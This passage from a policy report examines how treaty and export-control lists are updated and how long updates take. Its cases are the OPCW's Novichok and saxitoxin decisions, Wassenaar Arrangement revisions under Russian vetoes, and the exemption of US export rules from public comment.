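Waiting for consensus probably caused no delay. After Russia objected in April, the proposal had to go to the Conference's next session, and the next regular one was in November. The sponsors could have forced a vote then, but not much earlier.

### Two ways to count the closure time

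Counting from Salisbury, the first Novichok attack that the OPCW confirmed, closure took 826 days, or 27 months.

| Stage | From | To | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation to recognition | 4 March 2018 | 12 April 2018 | 39 |
| Recognition to proposal | 12 April 2018 | 16 October 2018 | 187 |
| Proposal to decision | 16 October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Decision to binding rule | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 193 |

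The decision stage was the longest, at almost half the total, and 232 of its 407 days came after Russia's objection.

Closure took 24 years and eight months if counted from October 1995, and 23 of those years had passed before anyone made a proposal. The 27-month figure fits the definition of closure time better because it starts from documented use of the weapon rather than public knowledge of it. But that figure leaves out two decades in which a country could have made Novichoks for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment, without declaring them under Schedule 1.

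Both counts end on the date the entries became binding on states under the treaty. Each government still had to check its own laws, and it had until 2 October 2020 to declare any undeclared facility already working with the new chemicals.

It's also unclear how much the new entries improved safety. The attack was already illegal, and a government willing to poison people in a foreign city would not have declared the poison first. The benefits are more indirect. Honest governments now have to declare any Novichoks they hold, inspectors can visit the sites, and the OPCW has added reference data on some of the compounds to the database its laboratories use to identify samples.

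### What the parties listed

The two decisions added four entries to Schedule 1. Entries 13 and 14 are broad families of Novichoks, entry 15 is one compound, and entry 16 contains the chemicals from the US Army patents.

The sponsors made their two families very broad. Each has a fixed core and four positions that can hold carbon groups of up to ten atoms. Kelle counts 879 such groups, excluding those that contain rings. Two of the positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are attached to the same nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter, and they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. That makes 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion, compounds in each family.

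Russia's versions of the same families allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each position and covered seven compounds. All seven already fell within the sponsors' definitions, so the OPCW gave them no separate entries and named three as examples in entries 13 and 14. Russia had complained that some of the larger molecules might not be very toxic. That may be true, but covering them would harm very few companies, because the scientific advisers found no commercial use for any of the families they reviewed. A wide definition also makes it harder to design a new agent just outside it.

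### Does a list entry publish a recipe?

Several governments worried during the talks that new entries would help others make Novichoks. An entry gives a chemical's structure, not how to make it, and conflicting versions of the structures had been in print for years. An official list could still help someone by confirming which versions were worth pursuing.

Breadth also gives some protection here, since a family of 300 billion compounds doesn't single out the few that matter. The sponsors chose very large molecules as examples of each family, which nobody had previously linked to Novichoks in print. They did not publicly explain the choice, but it looks like a deliberate attempt to avoid identifying the real agents. Russia's proposal named smaller, specific compounds, and the final text includes both sets.

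Researchers have published much more about Novichoks since 2018, including work on detection and decontamination. Emergency services need that research, and some of it would probably have followed the Salisbury poisonings even if Novichoks had not been added to the list.

### The saxitoxin change of 1999

The parties had used the simplified procedure once before, to relax a rule about saxitoxin, a chemical already listed in Schedule 1. Saxitoxin is a poison that builds up in shellfish during algal blooms known as red tides. More than 30 countries were testing shellfish for it and related toxins, and their laboratories needed tiny amounts of pure saxitoxin to calibrate the tests.

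The Convention required 30 days' notice before any Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border. According to OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), supplies of saxitoxin that used to arrive within days could now take six or eight weeks, and nobody could predict the next red tide. Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk, and suggested that transfers of less than 5 milligrams could meet urgent needs (one supplier's standard package contained 0.36 milligrams).

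The parties adopted almost the same limit. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI* describes a new paragraph on transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. It took effect on 31 October 1999, 13 months after the seminar and 30 months after the Convention did. National law took longer to change in many countries. OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) names Finland as the first country to report an amended law and notes that a number of others were still working on theirs the following January.

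The saxitoxin change amended the annex on verification, not the schedules. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that the Director-General could therefore call the 2019 update of the chemicals annex the first "in its history". Saxitoxin was a much easier case than Novichok because the evidence was public, the quantity was harmless and no government was accused. Thirteen months is probably close to the fastest the procedure can turn a well-described problem into a binding rule, unless the parties shorten the 180-day wait.

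### An agreed understanding instead of a list entry

In October 2002 Russian special forces pumped an aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and 125 people died from its effects. The chemicals acted on the central nervous system, as anaesthetics do. The Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so a government could argue that this use was legal.

Adding chemicals to the list would have been a poor way to settle that argument, because the objection was to spraying people with any chemical that acts on the brain. Many of these chemicals are medicines, and the Schedule 1 rules would make little sense for drugs that hospitals use every day.

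Switzerland was raising the issue by 2008, and by 2019 it was drafting a decision with Australia and the United States. On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that using these chemicals as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The parties relied on the Conference's general power to decide questions about the Convention, so they did not need a 90-day objection window or a 180-day wait.

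The decision was adopted without consensus, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Russia and China voted against it. According to the Russian news agency TASS, Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it banned and said there were about 10,000 of them. A list of 10,000 names would have been unworkable, which is a fair argument for describing the practice instead.

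The understanding came 19 years after the siege, but less than nine months after the Council recommended it. Unlike a listing, it creates no duty to declare the chemicals or admit inspectors. It may also bind the states that voted against it less firmly, because they can argue that a majority has no right to settle what the treaty means.

### Gaps in the schedules since 2020

The 2019 decisions added no precursors, the ingredients used to make a Novichok. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on such materials, added 22 of them to its own list, according to Costanzi (2020). Its members therefore control exports of those precursors, but the Convention doesn't require other countries to.

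Entry 15 had a different weakness. It covered a single compound and left its close relatives unlisted. In August 2020, about two and a half months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned and survived. The OPCW's analysis found a Novichok that combined features of entries 14 and 15 but fell under neither. Entry 15 might have covered it if it had defined a family of compounds. Nobody has shown that the poison's makers chose it because it was unlisted, and they may well have had it for years.

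Epibatidine, a toxin found in frogs, isn't in Schedule 1 either. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands said that epibatidine had killed him, according to Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin* (2026). Russia denied this.

No government appears to have proposed a change to the schedules since 2024. ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain responded to the Navalny and Skripal cases with sanctions on nine Russian people and organisations. Britain can impose sanctions without other governments' agreement and without publishing any chemical's structure.

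## How does the Wassenaar Arrangement revise its lists each year, and what happens when one member blocks?

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its lists by consensus. Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, they cannot vote when consensus fails. Since 2022 Russia has blocked several additions to the lists, and other members have responded by writing the blocked items into their own laws.

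The Arrangement succeeded COCOM, a Cold War committee through which 17 states, mostly Western, restricted exports to communist countries. COCOM closed in 1994, and 33 states, including Russia, founded the Arrangement two years later. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the new body aimed to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and sensitive technology, rather than target a particular group of adversaries as COCOM had.

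### From proposal to national law

A government that wants to add, change or delete an entry drafts the text and sends it to the other members. An Experts Group of national officials reviews the proposals during the year and prepares recommendations. The plenary, which usually meets in early December, adopts the changes that no member opposes, and each government then writes them into its own law.

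In December 2024, members adopted a control on technology for making the metal alloy powders that high-performance 3D printers use, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The European Commission added the 2024 changes to the EU list by a delegated act on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and the act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 November, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). It took effect the next day, just over 11 months after the plenary.

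The EU has kept to almost the same timetable three years running. The United States has been less regular.

| Jurisdiction | Wassenaar decision | National or EU rule | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | December 2017 | 24 October 2018 | 10 months |
| United States | December 2018 | 11 September 2020 | 21 months |
| United States | December 2019, six technologies | 5 October 2020 | 10 months |
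| United States | December 2021, priority items | 15 August 2022 | 8 months |
| United States | December 2021, remainder | From 24 February 2023 | 14 months |
| United States | December 2022 | 18 October 2023 | 10 months |
| EU | November 2023 | 8 November 2024 | 11 months |
| EU | December 2024 | 15 November 2025 | 11 months |
| EU | December 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 11 months |

BIS, the US export-control agency, took about ten months to issue *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) and *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) took twice as long. BIS controlled six technologies from the 2019 plenary just 24 days after that rule, going by the date in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to add emerging technologies*.

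BIS can also implement a year's decisions in stages. In August 2022 it imposed controls on two new semiconductor materials, an engine technology and software for designing the most advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations updated to reflect multilateral regime changes* describes how BIS left the rest for *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), six months later. So some of the American delay reflects priorities rather than the time needed to draft a regulation.

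Japan's timing is harder to establish. Its cabinet approved a revision of the export list in November 2025, according to a newsletter from the European Studies Unit (2025). If that revision adopted the December 2024 decisions, Japan took about as long as the EU.

These delays come on top of the annual cycle. Suppose a new machine appears in April 2024, just too late for that year's proposals. A government proposes an entry early in 2025, the members adopt it in December, and the EU rule takes effect in November 2026. By then the gap has been open for 31 months, although nobody objected or missed a deadline. The members can also lose a whole year, as they did in 2020, when they cancelled all their meetings because of the pandemic and the 2019 lists stayed in force.

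### The intrusion-software entry

In December 2013 the members agreed to control tools for breaking into computers and phones. Reporters and researchers had traced European spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the members responded within a few years, which was quick for Wassenaar.

The members defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They listed the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, because anyone who carried an infected phone across a border would then have been exporting it.

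Most of the trouble arose because "technology" in export control includes technical information. Security researchers also write programs that get past a device's defences, to show its maker a flaw. Under the new entry, a researcher who explained such a program to a software company abroad could be exporting controlled technology.

BIS published a draft rule on 20 May 2015, 17 months after the plenary. It proposed requiring licences for every destination except Canada. Researchers objected that attackers could exploit a flaw while its discoverer waited for permission to report it. Companies feared they would need licences to discuss security problems with their own foreign staff, or to use ordinary tools to test their defences. Inside Cybersecurity's *Commerce Dept.'s security bureau finalizes rule covering export controls* reports "substantial pushback" over the draft's scope and licensing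 burden.

The US government could not fully solve the problem by improving its own drafting, because the wording came from Wassenaar. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the government accepted in March 2016 that it had to renegotiate the entry. It needed the agreement of all 40 other members at the time, and got it in December 2017.

| Subject | 2013 wording | 2017 wording |
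| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems and software | For generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | For generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering it |
| Technical information | No exemption for security research | Exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
| Software updates | No specific exemption | Exempts tools that only deliver updates authorised by the system's owner or administrator |

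The new exemptions let researchers share details of a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and let companies exchange information while responding to an attack. The change from "operating" and "communicating with" to "command and control" narrowed the entry to tools that direct an intrusion.

The United States then took more than four years to control these items. BIS issued an interim final rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule exempted most exports from licensing but kept stricter conditions for some government buyers. By then more than eight years had passed since the first listing, roughly the first four because of the faulty wording and the rest because of the American rule-making process.

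Public commenters identified the mistake only after the members had settled the text in private. Consulting researchers on a draft in 2013 might have delayed the listing by a few months but avoided years of renegotiation.

### Russia's vetoes

Russia has used its veto to block list updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The Wassenaar members do not publish failed proposals, so outsiders can't count the vetoes or read Russia's reasons for each. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which argues that Russia values its seat partly because it can stop proposals that might harm its security or economy.

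Members have still agreed on some changes despite the veto. In 2022 they added controls on supersonic flight and submarine propulsion, and in 2024 on sub-orbital spacecraft and metal powders. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The members were also able to agree on a public statement. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two similar groups that include Russia, failed to agree on one in either 2022 or 2023.

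The number of updates is a poor guide to how well the procedure works, because members can revise dozens of uncontroversial entries and still leave out the technologies that matter most to them. The Commission said in 2025 that the previous year's changes had been few because of Russia's behaviour.

The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year. The members had announced no results by 5 December.

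### Coordinated national controls

CSIS describes US and European officials discussing a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024. They could not expel Russia without its consent. But because the arrangement is non-binding, members can control additional items at home, and several governments agreed on common technical descriptions and adopted them separately.

France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering some emerging technologies. On 6 September 2024 the United States followed with an interim final rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which added quantum computers and their components, chipmaking equipment, technology for an advanced type of transistor, and metal 3D-printing equipment. BIS said that several partner countries already controlled these items but that the relevant multilateral regime did not yet do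 so.

The US rule took effect on the day of publication, with 60 extra days for exports of quantum items to close partners. It requires a licence for every destination, but BIS created License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls") for countries with equivalent controls on the same item.

Suppose an American company has customers for a quantum component in two friendly countries, and only one has adopted the matching control. The company can ship to that country without a licence. It has to apply for a licence to ship to the other, which takes time even though BIS presumes approval for close partners. A government that adopts the control therefore makes it easier for its companies and laboratories to buy American equipment. BIS keeps a table of eligible countries on its website and said it would update the table as more countries adopted matching controls.

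The exemption gives governments a reason to join without a treaty or a vote, but only if they want the goods. Russia gets nothing from it, and a country gains nothing overall if its firms could lose more in sales to China than they would save in American paperwork.

The coalition has kept growing. New Zealand added national controls on some electronics, computers and materials-processing technology in October 2025. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports in *Dual-use and arms trade controls* that Russia's veto led "a growing number of states" and the EU to control items that members had proposed and discussed at Wassenaar.

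### How the EU added blocked items

National lists created a problem inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. If Spain controls a machine and a neighbour doesn't, an exporter may be able to export it through the neighbour. The Commission called this "forum shopping" and warned of a patchwork of rules, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

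EU law offers a partial remedy. A government can notify the Commission of its national list, which the Commission then publishes in a compilation. Other member states may require licences for the same items, but they don't have to. The Commission issued a new compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

A common rule needed a legal basis. Article 17(1) of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission change the EU list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the international regimes. For years the Commission used this power to copy what the regimes had agreed. It said it had no authority to impose EU-wide controls independently of the regimes, except on surveillance technology.

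Every EU member state except Cyprus belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) treats these as commitments under Article 17(1), even though Wassenaar had not adopted them. This is a generous reading of the article, since most people would expect a commitment accepted as a member of a regime to be one the regime had made. But the reading depended on unanimous support within the EU, so the Commission was hardly overruling the member states.

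The resulting delegated act was the first to add items without Wassenaar's consensus. It covered quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings and 3D-printing machines. The Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and Council on 5 June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted the act on 8 September. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had objected by early November, so the new list became binding on 15 November.

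The process took just under six months from the member states' commitment, but the EU still finished 14 months after the American rule. If the Wassenaar members had agreed to control quantum computers in December 2022, the EU would probably have controlled them by the end of 2023, almost two years earlier than it did.

The Commission repeated the method on 14 September 2026. The new act combined the 2025 decisions of three international regimes with additional commitments from member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). After another two-month scrutiny period, it took effect on 20 November. The additions include:

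- equipment for depositing two metals, molybdenum and ruthenium, on chips
- equipment for cleaning single wafers and for inspecting the masks that carry the patterns of the most advanced chips
- further advanced chips, semiconductor power switches and a type of rotary encoder, which measures the angle of a turning shaft
- 3D printers for explosives and similar energetic materials
- technology for developing compressors in gas turbine engines.

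*Check your material master*, a guide for exporters by the trade-software company AEB, lists most of these by entry. Bollhalder (2026) tells Swiss exporters in *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* that the EU is tightening its controls on certain technologies every year.

The Commission's power to make such changes lasts five years at a time. The first period began on 9 September 2021, so the Commission adopted the 2026 list days into the second. It was supposed to report on its use of the power nine months before the first period ended, but the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, about seven months late.

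That report also shows that much of the delay is a choice. Between 2021 and 2025 the Commission adopted six updates to the list, and each appeared in the Official Journal 9 to 13 weeks later. But when it adopted an act in May 2022 to remove Russia from the EU's general export authorisations, which allow certain exports without individual licences, the act appeared the next day.

### Common coverage or speed

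The best argument for consensus is that every member agrees to the same text, which other countries then copy. Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, calls the lists "a public good" in *General Debate Statement* and reports regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. A coalition's list has narrower backing, and exporters have to check which governments have adopted which version.

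Wassenaar's coverage has a large gap, though, because China has never belonged, and people there see the Arrangement as hostile and humiliating, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026). Consensus has also failed to settle doubts about legitimacy. China and several developing countries were already accusing the export-control regimes of unduly restricting peaceful trade, and a smaller coalition would be even easier to describe as a rich countries' club.

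CSIS emphasises the harm caused by delay, and criticises Wassenaar for requiring unanimity, meeting in plenary only once a year and having no practical way to remove Russia. When only a few countries can supply a technology, a coalition can act sooner and still cover nearly all of the supply. The clearest example is the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are made by a single Dutch company, ASML. For goods that dozens of countries produce, a coalition's controls would mostly shift sales to producers outside it.

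Coalitions also give their strongest member more influence. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older generations of ASML's machines, after the Dutch government had cooperated on restricting newer ones. Many Europeans responded by calling for a common EU approach. The Netherlands could have blocked such a control at Wassenaar, but it had no vote on the American one.

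SIPRI is less pessimistic about the regimes than CSIS. It sees them under significant strain, with states increasingly acting alone or through other frameworks, but it finds no serious effort to dismantle them and infers that many governments still value them. The coalition's members could adopt similar controls partly because their technical experts had already discussed the items at Wassenaar. US law requires the government to keep seeking a multilateral listing for the technologies it controlled in September 2024, but it can't get one while Russia objects.

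## Why can US export controls take effect before the public comments?

Congress has exempted BIS from the law that makes most US agencies publish a draft rule and consider comments before they regulate. This let BIS control quantum computers in September 2024 on the day it published the rule. The exemption also removes most of a company's grounds for challenging an export rule in court. But BIS still needs agreement inside the government, which can take far longer than a comment period.

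### The ordinary path of a regulation

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. Under section 553, an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments. After considering them, it publishes a final rule and explains its reasons. The agency must normally publish a new restriction at least 30 days before it takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can then sue, and a court can strike it down if, for example, the agency ignored a serious objection.

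The Act sets no deadline for finishing a rule. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments. With a 60-day period, the wait would be about 90 days even if officials reviewed the comments immediately. Controversial rules often take more than a year because officials have to answer the main objections well enough to survive a lawsuit.

Two exceptions are relevant. Section 553 does not apply to a rule that involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", according to the text reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", which means the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). The agency must include that finding and its reasons in the rule. It may have to defend its use of either exception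 in court.

Congress can also exempt a particular programme by statute, provided it does so expressly.

### Section 1762

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4821 (*Administrative procedure*), exempts nearly all "functions exercised" under the Act from two parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. These are the rulemaking procedure, including the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, and the provisions that let people challenge agency decisions in court. BIS can therefore skip the rulemaking procedure without showing that a rule is urgent or concerns foreign affairs.

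The Export Administration Act of 1979 already contained a similar exemption. The National Academies described the Act as the only major export-control statute that was not subject to the ordinary provisions on judicial review.

BIS can invoke section 1762 in one short paragraph. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its affiliates rule, which would apply Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed organisations. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites section 1762 and declares the action exempt from notice, public participation and "delay in effective date". In the next paragraph, BIS concludes that it did not have to analyse the effect on small businesses either, because no law required notice and comment. BIS filed the document on 5 November, and it took effect on publication four days later.

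BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) contains the same paragraph, nearly word for word. That suspension took effect on 10 November 2025, two days before the Federal Register published it.

In both documents, BIS also wrote that it had not yet considered the comments on the affiliates rule and would do so in later rulemaking. Companies had sent those comments by late October 2025. A year later, BIS had not responded to them, although it had twice changed the date the rule would apply. Section 1762 sets no deadline for BIS to respond to comments on an interim final rule.

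### What courts can still review

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List over forced labour, which the company denied using. Section 1762 barred an ordinary challenge, so the company argued that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers.

To win such a case, a company has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law isn't enough. The court compared the claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last-minute long throw in American football.

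The company pointed out that the passage of the 2018 Act requiring the government to list foreign parties gives reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism but does not mention human rights. The judges relied on a broader clause that allows "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, which elsewhere includes human rights among its aims. They found no clear prohibition on listing the mill and refused to suspend the listing while the case continued.

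In *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) thinks the court misread the statute. Teter argues that the 2018 Act should permit only controls with a genuine national-security purpose, and that some recent rules on foreign-made goods go further. But Teter thinks any challenge to these rules is unlikely to succeed. Companies could argue that Congress gave away too much of its lawmaking power, or seek compensation for a regulation that destroyed the value of their property. They can also contest a penalty that BIS imposes, because the exemption leaves penalties open to review. But waiting for a penalty is a considerable risk. Seagate, which makes disk drives, settled with BIS for nearly $300 million over sales to Huawei.

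In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling ended the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It is less of a threat to BIS than it may seem, because the holding rests on one of the provisions that section 1762 makes inapplicable to export controls.

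The D.C. Circuit had already described *ultra vires* review as more favourable to the agency than *Chevron*. If judges reheard the Xinjiang case now and decided that the company had the better reading of the Act, the company would still lose unless the Act clearly prohibited the listing. The court also gave the agency further deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security, and *Loper Bright* did not clearly remove that either. *Loper Bright* probably matters most in penalty cases, where a court with ordinary powers of review would no longer have to accept BIS's reading of an ambiguous provision.

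Constitutional claims also remain available, as Dong (2026) explains in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a restricted chip to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. A 25% charge on a more powerful chip followed. Dong argues that these payments are taxes, which only Congress can impose, and may violate the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

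Dong also has a better *ultra vires* argument than the Xinjiang mill had, because the 2018 Act states that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a licence application. The government could reply that the 25% is an import duty, which it collects when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies and states that tax Nvidia, but a willing one may be harder to find because many of these companies need BIS licences or the White House's goodwill.

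Recent lawsuits have had more success in seeking the government's reasons than in challenging its rules. In October 2025 a federal judge held that BIS had not justified withholding records about its listing of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). The case arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which section 1762 leaves in place. The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies doesn't have BIS's exemption. The D.C. Circuit partly overturned a ruling in the Pentagon's favor because the department had given no public rationale for listing a drone-maker, as Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports.

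### The route that requires comments

Congress did require notice and comment for one part of export control. The requirement is in Section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which directs the government to identify and then control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would keep the technology from spreading (text on FindLaw).

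BIS began in November 2018 by asking the public for help with criteria. It proposed no controls at that stage, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*.

Section 1758 has had modest results. BIS controlled six technologies in October 2020 and four more in August 2022 and counted them all as section 1758 technologies, but Wassenaar members had already agreed to control all ten. BIS issued its main restrictions on AI chips as interim final rules under its general powers in the Act.

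The comment period is only partly to blame for this. Deciding which early-stage technologies will matter to national security is also hard, and a control on research that dozens of countries are doing may achieve little. Still, an agency that can choose between the two routes has an obvious reason to choose the faster one.

### Agreement inside the government

Section 1762 does not speed up decisions within the executive branch. Other departments have a say in export rules, and the White House budget office reviews those it considers significant. BIS sent that office a final rule on AI exports on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft would have required US approval for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global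 AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

The rule BIS eventually issued that November restricts remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Although BIS has the legal power to act quickly, it did not write the rule itself. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

A January 2025 deregulatory order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. It has constrained BIS only weakly, partly because it exempts national-security rules. The order also didn't cover BIS's two suspensions of the affiliates rule, because BIS classed them as "not significant".

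Without a compulsory waiting period, officials' drafting and analysis take up a larger share of the total time, so staffing matters more. Moloney (2025) criticises long delays in Entity List decisions and recommends more money and staff. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe an unsettled period of institutional change at BIS.

Congress kept some control. The President must notify one committee in each chamber before changing the export regulations and explain the changes. The Congressional Review Act also still requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can overturn them by passing a resolution, although the President can veto the resolution.

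BIS tested the limits of that law with its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips issued in January 2025. That May, under a new administration, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, so it stayed in law, unenforced, for 18 months.

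### Two attempts to regulate cloud computing

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The aim was to stop hackers from renting American computers, and to identify foreigners who used them to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal implemented executive orders of January 2021 and October 2023. Because it did not come under the 2018 Act, BIS could not use section 1762. The 2021 order also told the Commerce Department to seek comments.

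The remote-access rule of November 2026 addressed a related problem under the 2018 Act. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) give the rule's dates. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* gives the earlier comment deadline.

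| | Customer-identification proposal | Remote-access rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text made public | 29 January 2024 | 16 November 2026 |
| Comments due | 29 April 2024 | Within 60 days after publication |
| In force | No final rule apparent by December 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

The contrast exaggerates what the exemption achieved. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it could have reconsidered that view at any time. The other proposal's comment period ended in April 2024, so it does not explain why the proposal was still unfinished more than two and a half years later. The administration changed in between, and the proposal would have required cloud companies to check and record the identities of a great many ordinary customers. Notice and comment gave opponents time to organise, but a determined administration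 could have finished the process.

### Surprise and its costs

Supporters of the exemption have a strong argument that it reduces evasion. Buyers can use a proposed rule to decide what to stockpile, and manufacturers, like the laser maker in the earlier example, can see which specification to design around. A rule that takes effect three days after its release gives them much less time to do either. Negotiators can also use the speed, although it lets BIS loosen controls as quickly as it tightens them. The United States suspended the affiliates rule less than two weeks after agreeing to do so in trade talks with China.

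The case for issuing rules without warning is weaker when BIS delays compliance anyway. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. That gave buyers four months' warning, more than the 90 days that a comment period and the ordinary 30-day wait would have taken. Draft rules also leak, as the press coverage of the withdrawn 2026 text shows.

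The main drawback of skipping comments is that rules are more likely to contain mistakes when they take effect. If BIS had issued its 2015 intrusion-software controls as an interim final rule instead of a proposal, security researchers would have had to comply with the faulty wording while they explained what was wrong with it. *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, a law review article, accepts that needless procedure harms government but argues that the public's interest in early involvement deserves real weight.

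Undoing a rule too casually also causes errors. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved an existing licence requirement, dating from 2023, to another part of the regulations. The requirement covered chip sales to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, BIS confirmed that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A formal proposal to rescind the rule would probably have raised the question before anyone had to act on the answer. Exporters also had to consider whether a later administration might penalise sales made in the meantime, since the government has five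 years to bring a case, as Pillsbury warned.

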